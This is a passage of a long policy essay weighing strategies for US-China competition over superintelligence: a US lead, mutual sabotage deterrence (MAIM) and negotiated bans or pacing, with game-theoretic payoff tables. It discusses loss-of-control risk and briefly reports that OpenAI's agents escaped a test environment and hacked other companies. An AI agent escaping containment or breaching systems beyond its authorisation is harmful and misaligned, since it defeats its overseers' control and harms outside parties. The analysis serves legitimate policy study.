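The Trump administration also wants the United States to stay ahead, but mostly for other reasons. The White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), opens with Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to the government's web page for the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits. That argument doesn't depend on superintelligence being possible.

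Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) described the plan as permission for industry to move as fast as it wants. The plan calls for removing federal rules that hinder AI and withholding federal AI funding from states with burdensome AI rules. But it also takes some technical risks seriously. The full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and recommends research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

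In August 2026 Trump said the United States was "way ahead" of China, according to Prokerala's *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). He was open to regulation as long as American companies could keep leading. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Asked about this the next day, Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but feared losing the country's edge over China.

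In October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Clayton came closest to giving the government its own safety argument for staying ahead when he said, "Being first will better enable us to address those risks" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he had already rejected a pause and compared his approach to the early days of aviation, when the government promoted flying and safety together. His group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to assess the risks.

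Trump took the same position abroad on 19 November, when he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States led the world in "superintelligence", by which he meant AI in general. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management. According to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), he also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it.

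Aschenbrenner and Amodei treat part of the US lead as time to work on safety. Trump and Clayton expect safety to follow from being first, and neither has said the country should ever give up any of its lead. If the United States really is "way ahead", it should be able to pause for four months without losing that lead.

### Would anyone spend the lead?

A lead makes a pause possible but does not guarantee one. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning. Real American companies also compete with one another. If OpenAI stopped for four months, Google or Anthropic might overtake it, even if every Chinese company were a year behind.

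Amodei answered in the ChinaTalk interview that one law can bind all the American companies, whereas nobody can impose one on both the United States and China. This is true, but the administration has preferred voluntary safeguards, and Trump's response to the call for a slowdown in September suggests he would resist a compulsory one.

Supporters can reply that the lead is necessary even if it isn't sufficient, since a president might waste a year's lead but couldn't choose to pause without one. This is a good argument against letting China catch up. It is a weaker defence of loosening safety rules, because looser rules are certain to reduce safety, while the later pause is only a possibility. A law requiring a pause when a system failed certain tests would make the promise to pause more believable, though Congress would have to pass it before the emergency.

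Some writers accept that the United States is far ahead and draw the opposite conclusion from Trump's. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the United States has ten times China's compute and that this gives it a lead of one or two years. If so, safety rules that delayed it by a few months would not lose the race. *America First* goes further and argues that the United States could slow down alone, because no other country can produce a frontier model. Both arguments are weaker if the gap between the two countries' models is only several months, as Anthropic believes.

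### Would China wait to lose?

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China letting the United States acquire the means to disarm it, and then accepting American terms. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and two co-authors argued in March 2025 that an American drive for superintelligence could provoke a pre-emptive Chinese attack. They were responding to a congressional commission's proposal, which they wrote "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide". Schmidt had chaired an earlier commission that warned in 2021 about China's progress in AI. Its report had a lasting influence on policy, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

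Experts at the research organisation RAND doubted that such attacks would work, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025). They argued that cloud computing would leave few central sites to destroy, and that states would struggle to tell how far a rival had got. But a government that can't see its rival's progress may assume the worst, and even a failed attack can start a war.

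Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, because each side will want to disable the other's data centres before it is too late. He proposes that the United States offer China a deal once American victory is clear, so that China has a better option than a desperate attack. But China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that could soon destroy its nuclear forces, and it would have little time left to act when the offer came. An earlier offer, with some benefits provided in advance, might be easier to believe.

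The other reply is that restraint would achieve nothing because China will race anyway. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States has to assume a full Chinese effort. In CFR's interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls the idea that China won't slow down if America does "complete BS". Another argument for staying ahead, made by Anthropic, is that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression. Such an advantage might deter China once it existed, but China would still have a reason to attack while the United States was acquiring it.

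Most of the chips behind the American lead come from Taiwan, so China's leaders have more reason to cut off the supply the more decisive they think that lead will be. Aschenbrenner noted that AGI and China's readiness to invade Taiwan were both forecast for around 2027. He compared Taiwan's position to that of Berlin in 1960 if the city had held most of the world's uranium.

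## The case for deterrence through threatened sabotage

Schmidt wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data. The three agree with Aschenbrenner that sole possession of superintelligence could be decisive. But they think no great power, including China, would let a rival finish such a project without interfering, so each can hold the other back by threatening to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War principle that neither superpower could start a nuclear war and survive it.

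### How the threat is supposed to work

If American developers were close to superintelligence and China were well behind, China's leaders would have little reason to trust an American promise to use the system peacefully, and they would be no safer if the developers lost control of it. Both dangers would give them reason to disable the project early. American officials can foresee this, so they should expect to lose the project and decide not to begin it. The same reasoning would deter China if it were ahead.

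The three most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", their name for the fully automated AI research behind an intelligence explosion. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call it the most plausible path to dominance and a plausible way to lose control. They also argue that both countries can already interfere. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and are too big and hot to put underground easily, most developers have lax security, and a powerful state could block the chip supply chain, which runs through Taiwan, for months or years.

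Sabotage would escalate in stages. A state would first spy on its rival's project, then interfere with it covertly, then launch open cyberattacks, then strike data centres, and finally enter a wider conflict. Each stage would warn the rival and give it a chance to stop. The paper recommends that governments discuss in advance what would provoke them, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and develop ways to check on each other. It doesn't ask the United States to stop competing, and it also recommends keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands.

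States have sabotaged dangerous technology before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that governments will take such risks, but they are weak evidence about how two large nuclear powers would act toward each other. Neither Germany nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and North Korea built a nuclear arsenal despite the sabotage.

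MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that it will become the default as nations recognise the possibility. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney points out that the forecast could be right even if the recommendation is wrong. For example, someone might expect China to sabotage American AI and still prefer that it didn't.

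### Acting first instead of retaliating

Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to destroy its attacker after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to destroy a project before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear development. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that states could reliably retaliate or tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja think the difference answers these objections, since MAIM requires neither ability. A developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back even if nobody could prove who was behind it.

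Researchers at RAND think the difference makes MAIM much less stable. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was the first long critique, published within days of the MAIM paper. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Mazarr argued that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. Each superpower could then retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked, an ability known as a second strike, so neither could gain by attacking first. A state could wait without losing the power to respond. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may find that its rival's superintelligence can block any attack.

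A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the contrast precise. In its nuclear case, a first strike costs *I* and has a chance *p* of disarming the enemy, which brings a gain of *V*. If the strike fails, the attacker suffers damage *D*. Attacking breaks even when *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* = 0, so the prize has to be worth at least

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*.

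With an attack cost of 1 and damage of 100 if the strike fails, a strike with an even chance of working needs a prize of 102 to break even. If a secure second strike cuts that chance to 10%, the prize has to be 910. Doubling the damage then raises it to 1,810, so the prospect of a more destructive war strengthens deterrence.

In the same paper's model of a race to AGI, the threshold for holding back doesn't depend on how much damage a catastrophe would do. A state that holds back doesn't prevent the catastrophe, because its rival may cause it anyway, so even a very frightened government has no reason to wait. MAIM can be read as an attempt to provide that reason, since waiting is safer if a state can also stop its rival. That depends on the state noticing the danger in time and on its sabotage working.

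### Seeing the trigger in time

AI progress is harder to observe than a missile launch, which is a distinct event. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about which of them is ahead.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants a halt to frontier AI development, criticized the proposed trigger, the start of a recursion, in *Refining MAIM* (2025). David Abecassis, who wrote the paper, objects that fully automated research is about the latest point at which anyone could react. AI also takes over research gradually, so a developer can approach the trigger in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. An earlier trigger would be hard to define, because a model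 built to be good at ordinary programming will probably be good at AI research too. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible in the work that coding agents do for AI companies.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them. Delaney adds that NATO doesn't specify when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew NATO never would. If talks fail to make a threat clear, a mild act of sabotage can.

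These are good examples of vague responses, but the provocation in each is easy to see. A government would notice a national blackout or a foreign jet, but it would need spies or inspectors to learn that AIs have taken over a rival's research. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the threat of sabotage would give a state the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with each country's own spying and move to inspections later, which leaves the early period the most dangerous.

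In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes how spies might misjudge a rival's AI program. They could count chips but miss a new algorithm. DeepSeek's R1, for example, seems to have surprised senior American officials. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, spies could mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Spying may itself provoke a crisis, since the agents who monitor a project can also steal from it.

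False alarms could be common even if the spies are good. Say there is one chance in ten that a rival has a bid under way in a given year. The spies detect a real bid 90% of the time, and in a year without one they raise a false alarm 10% of the time. Over 100 such years, they would correctly report nine of the ten real bids and raise nine false alarms in the other 90 years. Half of all their warnings would be wrong, and a government that attacked on every warning would attack an innocent project as often as a guilty one. (The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever real bids are rare.)

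The gradual escalation that is meant to make MAIM safer works only if AI progress is fairly slow. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis fears that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, whereas most projections put it at months to years. In *AI 2027*, getting from the superhuman programmer to superintelligence takes about nine months, though the scenario's margin of error includes times under two months. Nine months is probably long enough for a government to act on plans it has already made, but two would leave little time to confirm a suspicion, try a mild form of sabotage and see whether the other side backs down.

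### Whether the damage would last

Sabotage may only delay an AI project, whereas nuclear weapons can destroy a country in a way that it may never recover from. Abecassis notes that developers monitor a model's training closely, so they may notice interference and resume from an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, which he admits are a limited sample, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI, and both continued developing it more slowly. Even physical strikes did not stop development in any of these games.

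According to Mazarr, an attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets, which neither side could do without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that only some sites matter, because frontier development needs huge concentrations of hardware. This answer is reasonable as long as the hardware stays concentrated and the attacker knows which sites are used for the dangerous work. Developers could respond by spreading the work across many sites, although that would cost money and slow them down.

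Better defences against sabotage might make deterrence less stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer mutual deterrence to a race, but they warn that AI may make covert sabotage much harder. If projects could resist everything short of a missile strike, a state would have no other threat to make, and the balance would be dangerously unstable.

MAIM therefore requires both countries to leave their most valuable AI projects somewhat exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and have options short of a strike. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wanted the laboratories locked down. If China can sabotage a laboratory, it can probably steal from it too, and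 few American officials are likely to accept that risk for the sake of stability.

### When the threat would deter

Suppose a government values being the only one to get superintelligence at 10 points and holding back at 0, and loses 5 points if it makes a bid and its rival stops it. If *q* is the chance that the rival detects the bid and stops it through sabotage, the expected value of trying is 10(1 − *q*) − 5*q*. The threat deters the government only if this value is negative, which requires *q* to be above two-thirds.

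The rival must detect the bid in time and then sabotage it successfully, so *q* is the chance of timely detection multiplied by the chance that sabotage succeeds after detection. The table applies this to four invented projects. In the last column, the loss is 20 points instead of 5.

| Project | Detection | Sabotage works if the rival detects the bid | Rival stops the bid | Average result, losing 5 | Average result, losing 20 |
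|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible and exposed | 90% | 90% | 81% | −2.2 | −14.3 |
| Visible but hardened | 90% | 60% | 54% | +1.9 | −6.2 |
| Secret but exposed | 50% | 90% | 45% | +3.3 | −3.5 |
| Secret and hardened | 50% | 60% | 30% | +5.5 | +1.0 |

With a loss of 5, the threat deters only the visible and exposed project. Neither visibility nor exposure can make up for a lack of the other. For example, a rival that notices a secret project half the time can stop it at most half the time, however good its sabotage. The table also assumes that the rival is always willing to act. If it held back half the time, its chance of stopping even the first project would fall to about 41%, too low to deter.

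A loss of 20 deters three of the four, but inflicting a loss that large would mean attacking much more than the AI project. Deterrence theorists distinguish between denial, which makes an action likely to fail, and punishment, which harms whoever takes the action even if it succeeds. Abecassis thinks that MAIM's sabotage can't reliably deny superintelligence, so a state would have to add punishment, which is more likely to escalate. Denial is even less reliable when a government can keep trying. If a rival stops the hardened project 54% of the time, a government that isn't deterred and tries three times has about an 84% chance of succeeding at least once.

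Rehman and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that a government loses about as much by giving up a project as by having a rival destroy it. In the example, a government would then lose 0 points if stopped, the same as if it held back, so it would risk nothing by trying. The same is true if it expects to lose 5 points by holding back because its rival will go ahead anyway. In either case, it would be deterred only if sabotage were certain. Each government therefore needs to believe that the threat restrains the other side as well.

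Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to go ahead. The threat could push it towards less dangerous methods and make it spend research money on protection. If it ignored every warning, other states would learn how determined it was. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a government would really keep racing if it expected other states to act on the threat. Slowing and steering a rival would be worthwhile, but it would achieve much less than persuading both sides not to bid for superintelligence.

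### The risk of war

Rehman and colleagues' gravest warning is that the two countries would be committed to starting a war over ambiguous evidence. Each would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja apply those words to the bid for dominance instead, and regard sabotage as self-defence. They agree that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead to war, but think the race itself creates these dangers. They argue that rational states without an agreement would escalate anyway, and that MAIM would at least give them warnings, talks and known limits.

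The strength of that reply depends on whether superintelligence arrives suddenly. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between a discovery and its military use, so that nobody would face a single moment at which to attack or submit. He saw no sign in 2026 that either government was thinking in MAIM's terms. If he is right, adopting MAIM as official doctrine could teach both sides to fear a moment that would never have come, but if Hendrycks is right, they will come to fear it anyway and will be better off having discussed it. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

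Game theory supports the forecast more than the recommendation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. The United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in Root's model they end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation can become possible once the model includes growing risks to both countries, such as losing control of AI. The results depend on the payoffs Root chose, but they give little reason to expect mutual sabotage to settle into a peaceful balance.

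Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. His figures also imply a 17% chance (70% × 60% × 40%) that China attacks another nuclear power and fails to make it back down. The estimate is a personal judgement, and strictly speaking it leaves out the best case for MAIM, in which the threat succeeds and nobody attacks.

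Several critics would instead make attack less tempting. Mazarr proposes that each country promise not to attack the other's AI, improve its intelligence gathering, continue its own research, and protect its data centres and wider society. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to concentrate on surviving the transition, whatever course it takes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks at how Washington could reassure its rivals, for example by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI's behaviour. A rival might reasonably doubt that a dominant United States would keep those rules.

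These proposals conflict with MAIM over whether data centres should be protected. Mazarr wants them hidden, dispersed and defended so that nobody can gain by attacking them, while Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay visible and vulnerable. Hiding data centres would also make it harder for foreign inspectors to confirm that a country was keeping an agreement.

Abecassis would keep the threat but move the line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A state can detect these far more easily than a change in how a laboratory does its research, and it would have longer to respond. But such a line would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI. The United States and China would both have to give up systems they want, and a threat alone is unlikely to persuade either of them to do so.

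## The case for a negotiated limit

An agreement would at least assure each government that if it held back, the other would have to as well. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that both governments should want one. Unusually, they start from the beliefs of people who want to race, such as Aschenbrenner. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A US congressional commission wanted to imitate that project for AGI.

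Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. They also assume that governments are rational, know about this advantage and care most about their own survival. They don't defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be extremely dangerous, even for the winner.

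### How the winner could lose

The most immediate danger is war. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the threat of sabotage to deter both sides, but Katzke and Futerman count it as a drawback of racing. China might risk a cyberattack or a conventional strike in the hope that it wouldn't lead to nuclear war.

They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of attack. China might not have noticed what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and the United States has nobody to beat. The United States might keep its project secret, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it expects to win, but that requires a race so close that the United States has no lead to use for safety work. Better security doesn't solve the problem either. It could stop China from keeping up by stealing American research, but that would give China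 more reason to attack.

Even on Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, racing could make sense if a president expected China to notice in three years and wanted to finish before then. But a crash programme would probably alert China sooner.

Another danger is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no view on how likely this is in general, but argue that a decisive advantage makes it both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's. Their most original point is that the conditions that make winning most valuable also make it most dangerous. An advantage is likely to become decisive only if AI improves very quickly, since a rival could keep up with slow progress or interfere in time, and very quick progress would leave researchers little time to develop new safety methods.

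Victory could also end American democracy. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have much the same advantage over the rest of the country as the country had over China. A race would increase this danger because the project would have to be quick and secret. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win because a democracy can correct its mistakes, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that democracy would survive victory. They are less convincing here because they show only that a few people could seize power, not that they would. Congress could also try to divide control of the system in advance.

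### When each side would rather hold back

Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a two-player game. In the table, the first number in each pair is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their own table gives the 2 to the side that holds back alone, which contradicts their description of the game. The version here follows the description.)

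If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by holding back too and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each side therefore does best by copying the other. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each could catch a hare alone.

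Now suppose that racing alone is worth 12 instead of 2. Each government would then do better by racing, whatever the other did. Both would race and get 1 each, although they would get 10 each if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would still race.

The main disagreement is therefore about whether winning alone is better than mutual restraint. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10, a superintelligence under its owner's control is worth 15, and a disaster, such as a major war or a loss of control, is worth 0. With a 10% chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 13.5 on average, more than mutual restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 50% chance, racing alone is worth only 7.5, and the game is a stag hunt. The two options are worth the same when the chance of disaster is one in three.

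In a stag hunt, each government still needs some confidence that the other will hold back. If that confidence is *p*, then with Katzke and Futerman's numbers, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11%, which is why they think an agreement could work even if monitoring is far from perfect. The next table shows how much this threshold depends on the danger of racing, if the other payoffs stay the same.

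| Chance of disaster from racing alone | Value of racing alone | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 2 | 11% |
| 50% | 7.5 | 29% |
| 40% | 9 | 50% |
| 10% | 13.5 | No level is enough |

If victory is worth 15, Katzke and Futerman's low figure for racing alone implies about an 87% chance of disaster, which few people would accept. They could reply that 15 is too high, because a government that cares mainly about survival gains little from victory if it is already safe. But a government that wants the dominance Trump has called for would value victory more and accept a greater risk.

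The result also depends on Katzke and Futerman's assumption that a government would regard human extinction and total defeat as equally bad. If extinction counted as −20 instead of 0, a 14% chance of it would be enough to make mutual restraint better than winning. Even without that change, they show how an agreement could appeal to a government that cares only about itself. In their example, the United States builds superintelligence because it sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds and a 20% risk of China building it first if it holds back. An agreement that cut the risk of China building it first below 10% would reverse the decision.

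*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents a model in which one country can be ahead. Each country either pauses, which the model treats as completely safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both countries think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If they fear it less, they may be in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if the other does, or they may both race, especially when they are almost level. The leader may also pause alone while the country behind races to overtake it.

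Roussel and colleagues think a joint pause is becoming more plausible because fear of losing control is growing. They cite warnings from leading researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the model depends on what the two governments believe, and American polls are poor evidence of what China's leaders think.

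*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more pessimistic, arguing that a voluntary pause would probably fail because it leaves the payoffs unchanged, so even a frightened government would have no reason to wait. To work, an agreement would have to make a secret project likely to fail or make keeping the agreement more rewarding.

### A ban, a slower pace or rules on use

People who call for limits on AI want different things. A ban would stop work towards superintelligence, whereas pacing would only slow it down. Rules on use would forbid particular applications without restricting development.

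The best-known call for a ban is a statement that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published in October 2025. It calls for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, the statement had over 50,000 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

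Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty for such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Abecassis also wrote MIRI's critique of MAIM. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could still use existing AI that was safe.

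The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic that chips perform. It would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the limit would rule out new models trained at even that scale. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) outside a monitored site. Because better algorithms get more out of the same compute, the treaty would also restrict research.

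Scher and colleagues argue for a treaty mainly because nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. Many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and Scher and colleagues argue that governments would never accept such a risk from, say, a nuclear plant. Unlike Katzke and Futerman's argument, theirs doesn't depend on the assumption that superintelligence would win wars. They concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet.

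The call for a slower pace has come largely from the AI industry. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, points out that they wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now.

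The letter quoted at length in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* identifies "intense competitive pressure" on both companies and countries as a problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. The companies could be in one even if their governments are in a stag hunt, since a company may lose its customers by waiting. A government can change the companies' payoffs by law, but changing the payoffs between two governments requires an agreement.

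In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter and wanted companies to slow down immediately. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. By September 2026, AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had shown what could go wrong. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research before models became critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him.

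In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposed a law with speed limits on AI that improves itself. He gave three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. A pause that bound everyone would remove only the concern about authoritarian states. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included all the relevant parties.

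A limit on the speed of AI development also requires a way to measure that speed. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI suggested a measure in November based on how well its models predict text after their initial training. This measure wouldn't capture everything that makes a model dangerous, and OpenAI would have to report it honestly.

Rules on use would be the easiest to accept. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Amodei's September essay describes four levels of possible coordination with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Katzke and Futerman propose separate agreements on military drones, automated cyberattacks and biological weapons because they think a treaty covering all AI would fail. But the United States and China could fully comply with a ban on AI-designed biological weapons and still race to superintelligence.

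### What the United States would give up

Many Americans see any limit as giving up a lead for nothing. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected to the 2025 statement on the same grounds, warning that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

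This is a reasonable objection to stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 behind if it couldn't follow American work so closely. With a milder slowdown, the United States would therefore lose part of its lead but probably not all of it, because China would have less to copy. Copying can help China catch up with the last American model but not go beyond it, so China's dependence on American work gives the United States some time but not a permanent limit.

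A mutual slowdown, unlike a unilateral one, could preserve the American lead while giving safety researchers more time. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries halve their speed. China would then need 12 months, instead of six, to reach the current American level. If only the United States halved its speed, China would catch up in a year.

The United States would give up more under a long ban, and Scher and colleagues admit that it would lose its technological lead. It would lose the chance to use that lead to build superintelligence, but would no longer have to fear a Chinese one. Katzke and Futerman think this is a good trade because pursuing superintelligence is so dangerous. They also say that the United States can seek a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence.

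The exchange fails if China cheats successfully, as Aschenbrenner fears. In terms of the game, his objection to a treaty is that racing alone is worth more than 10. Katzke and Futerman would answer that a secret Chinese superintelligence might escape China's control as easily as an American one might escape America's. If Chinese leaders don't believe that, they may cheat even though both countries would be safer with the agreement.

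American supporters of pacing also need to offer terms China could want. Amodei would keep restricting China's access to chips while asking it to coordinate on safety. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony, according to Alberto. The New Indian Express similarly criticizes the plan, arguing that greater fear of a catastrophe, rather than fewer chips, would make China more likely to hold back. A large enough chip shortage might make racing look hopeless, but it wouldn't make an agreement more attractive.

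If China valued mutual restraint at 4 instead of 10, because the agreement left it permanently behind, it would need 33% confidence in American restraint instead of 11%. If it also valued racing alone at 5, no amount of confidence would be enough. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses in return for joining. China would probably have to receive some version of that offer, which would mean relaxing controls that many Americans regard as the source of their lead.

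### If the premises are false

Some critics reject the idea that superintelligence would decide the rivalry. Bauschard (*The Race to What?*, 2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He points out that manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

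Katzke and Futerman could accept most of this, since their argument is conditional on superintelligence giving a decisive advantage. If it doesn't, the United States has less reason to race, China has less reason to attack, and a treaty is less necessary. Ordinary competition may then be safe enough. But governments act on what they believe, so a false belief in decisive advantage could still start a war.

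Scher and colleagues' argument would still hold if an AI gave no country a lasting military advantage, because people could lose control of the AI anyway. Someone who thinks both military dominance and loss of control are unlikely would have little reason to support a ban, and might reasonably object to giving up new medicines and economic growth for it.

China may also not see superintelligence as a military prize. Transformer reports evidence that American talk of a race misrepresents China's AI priorities and has made cooperation harder. If China isn't pursuing superintelligence, it would lose little by promising not to build it, but it would also have little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

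## The view that China is not racing to superintelligence

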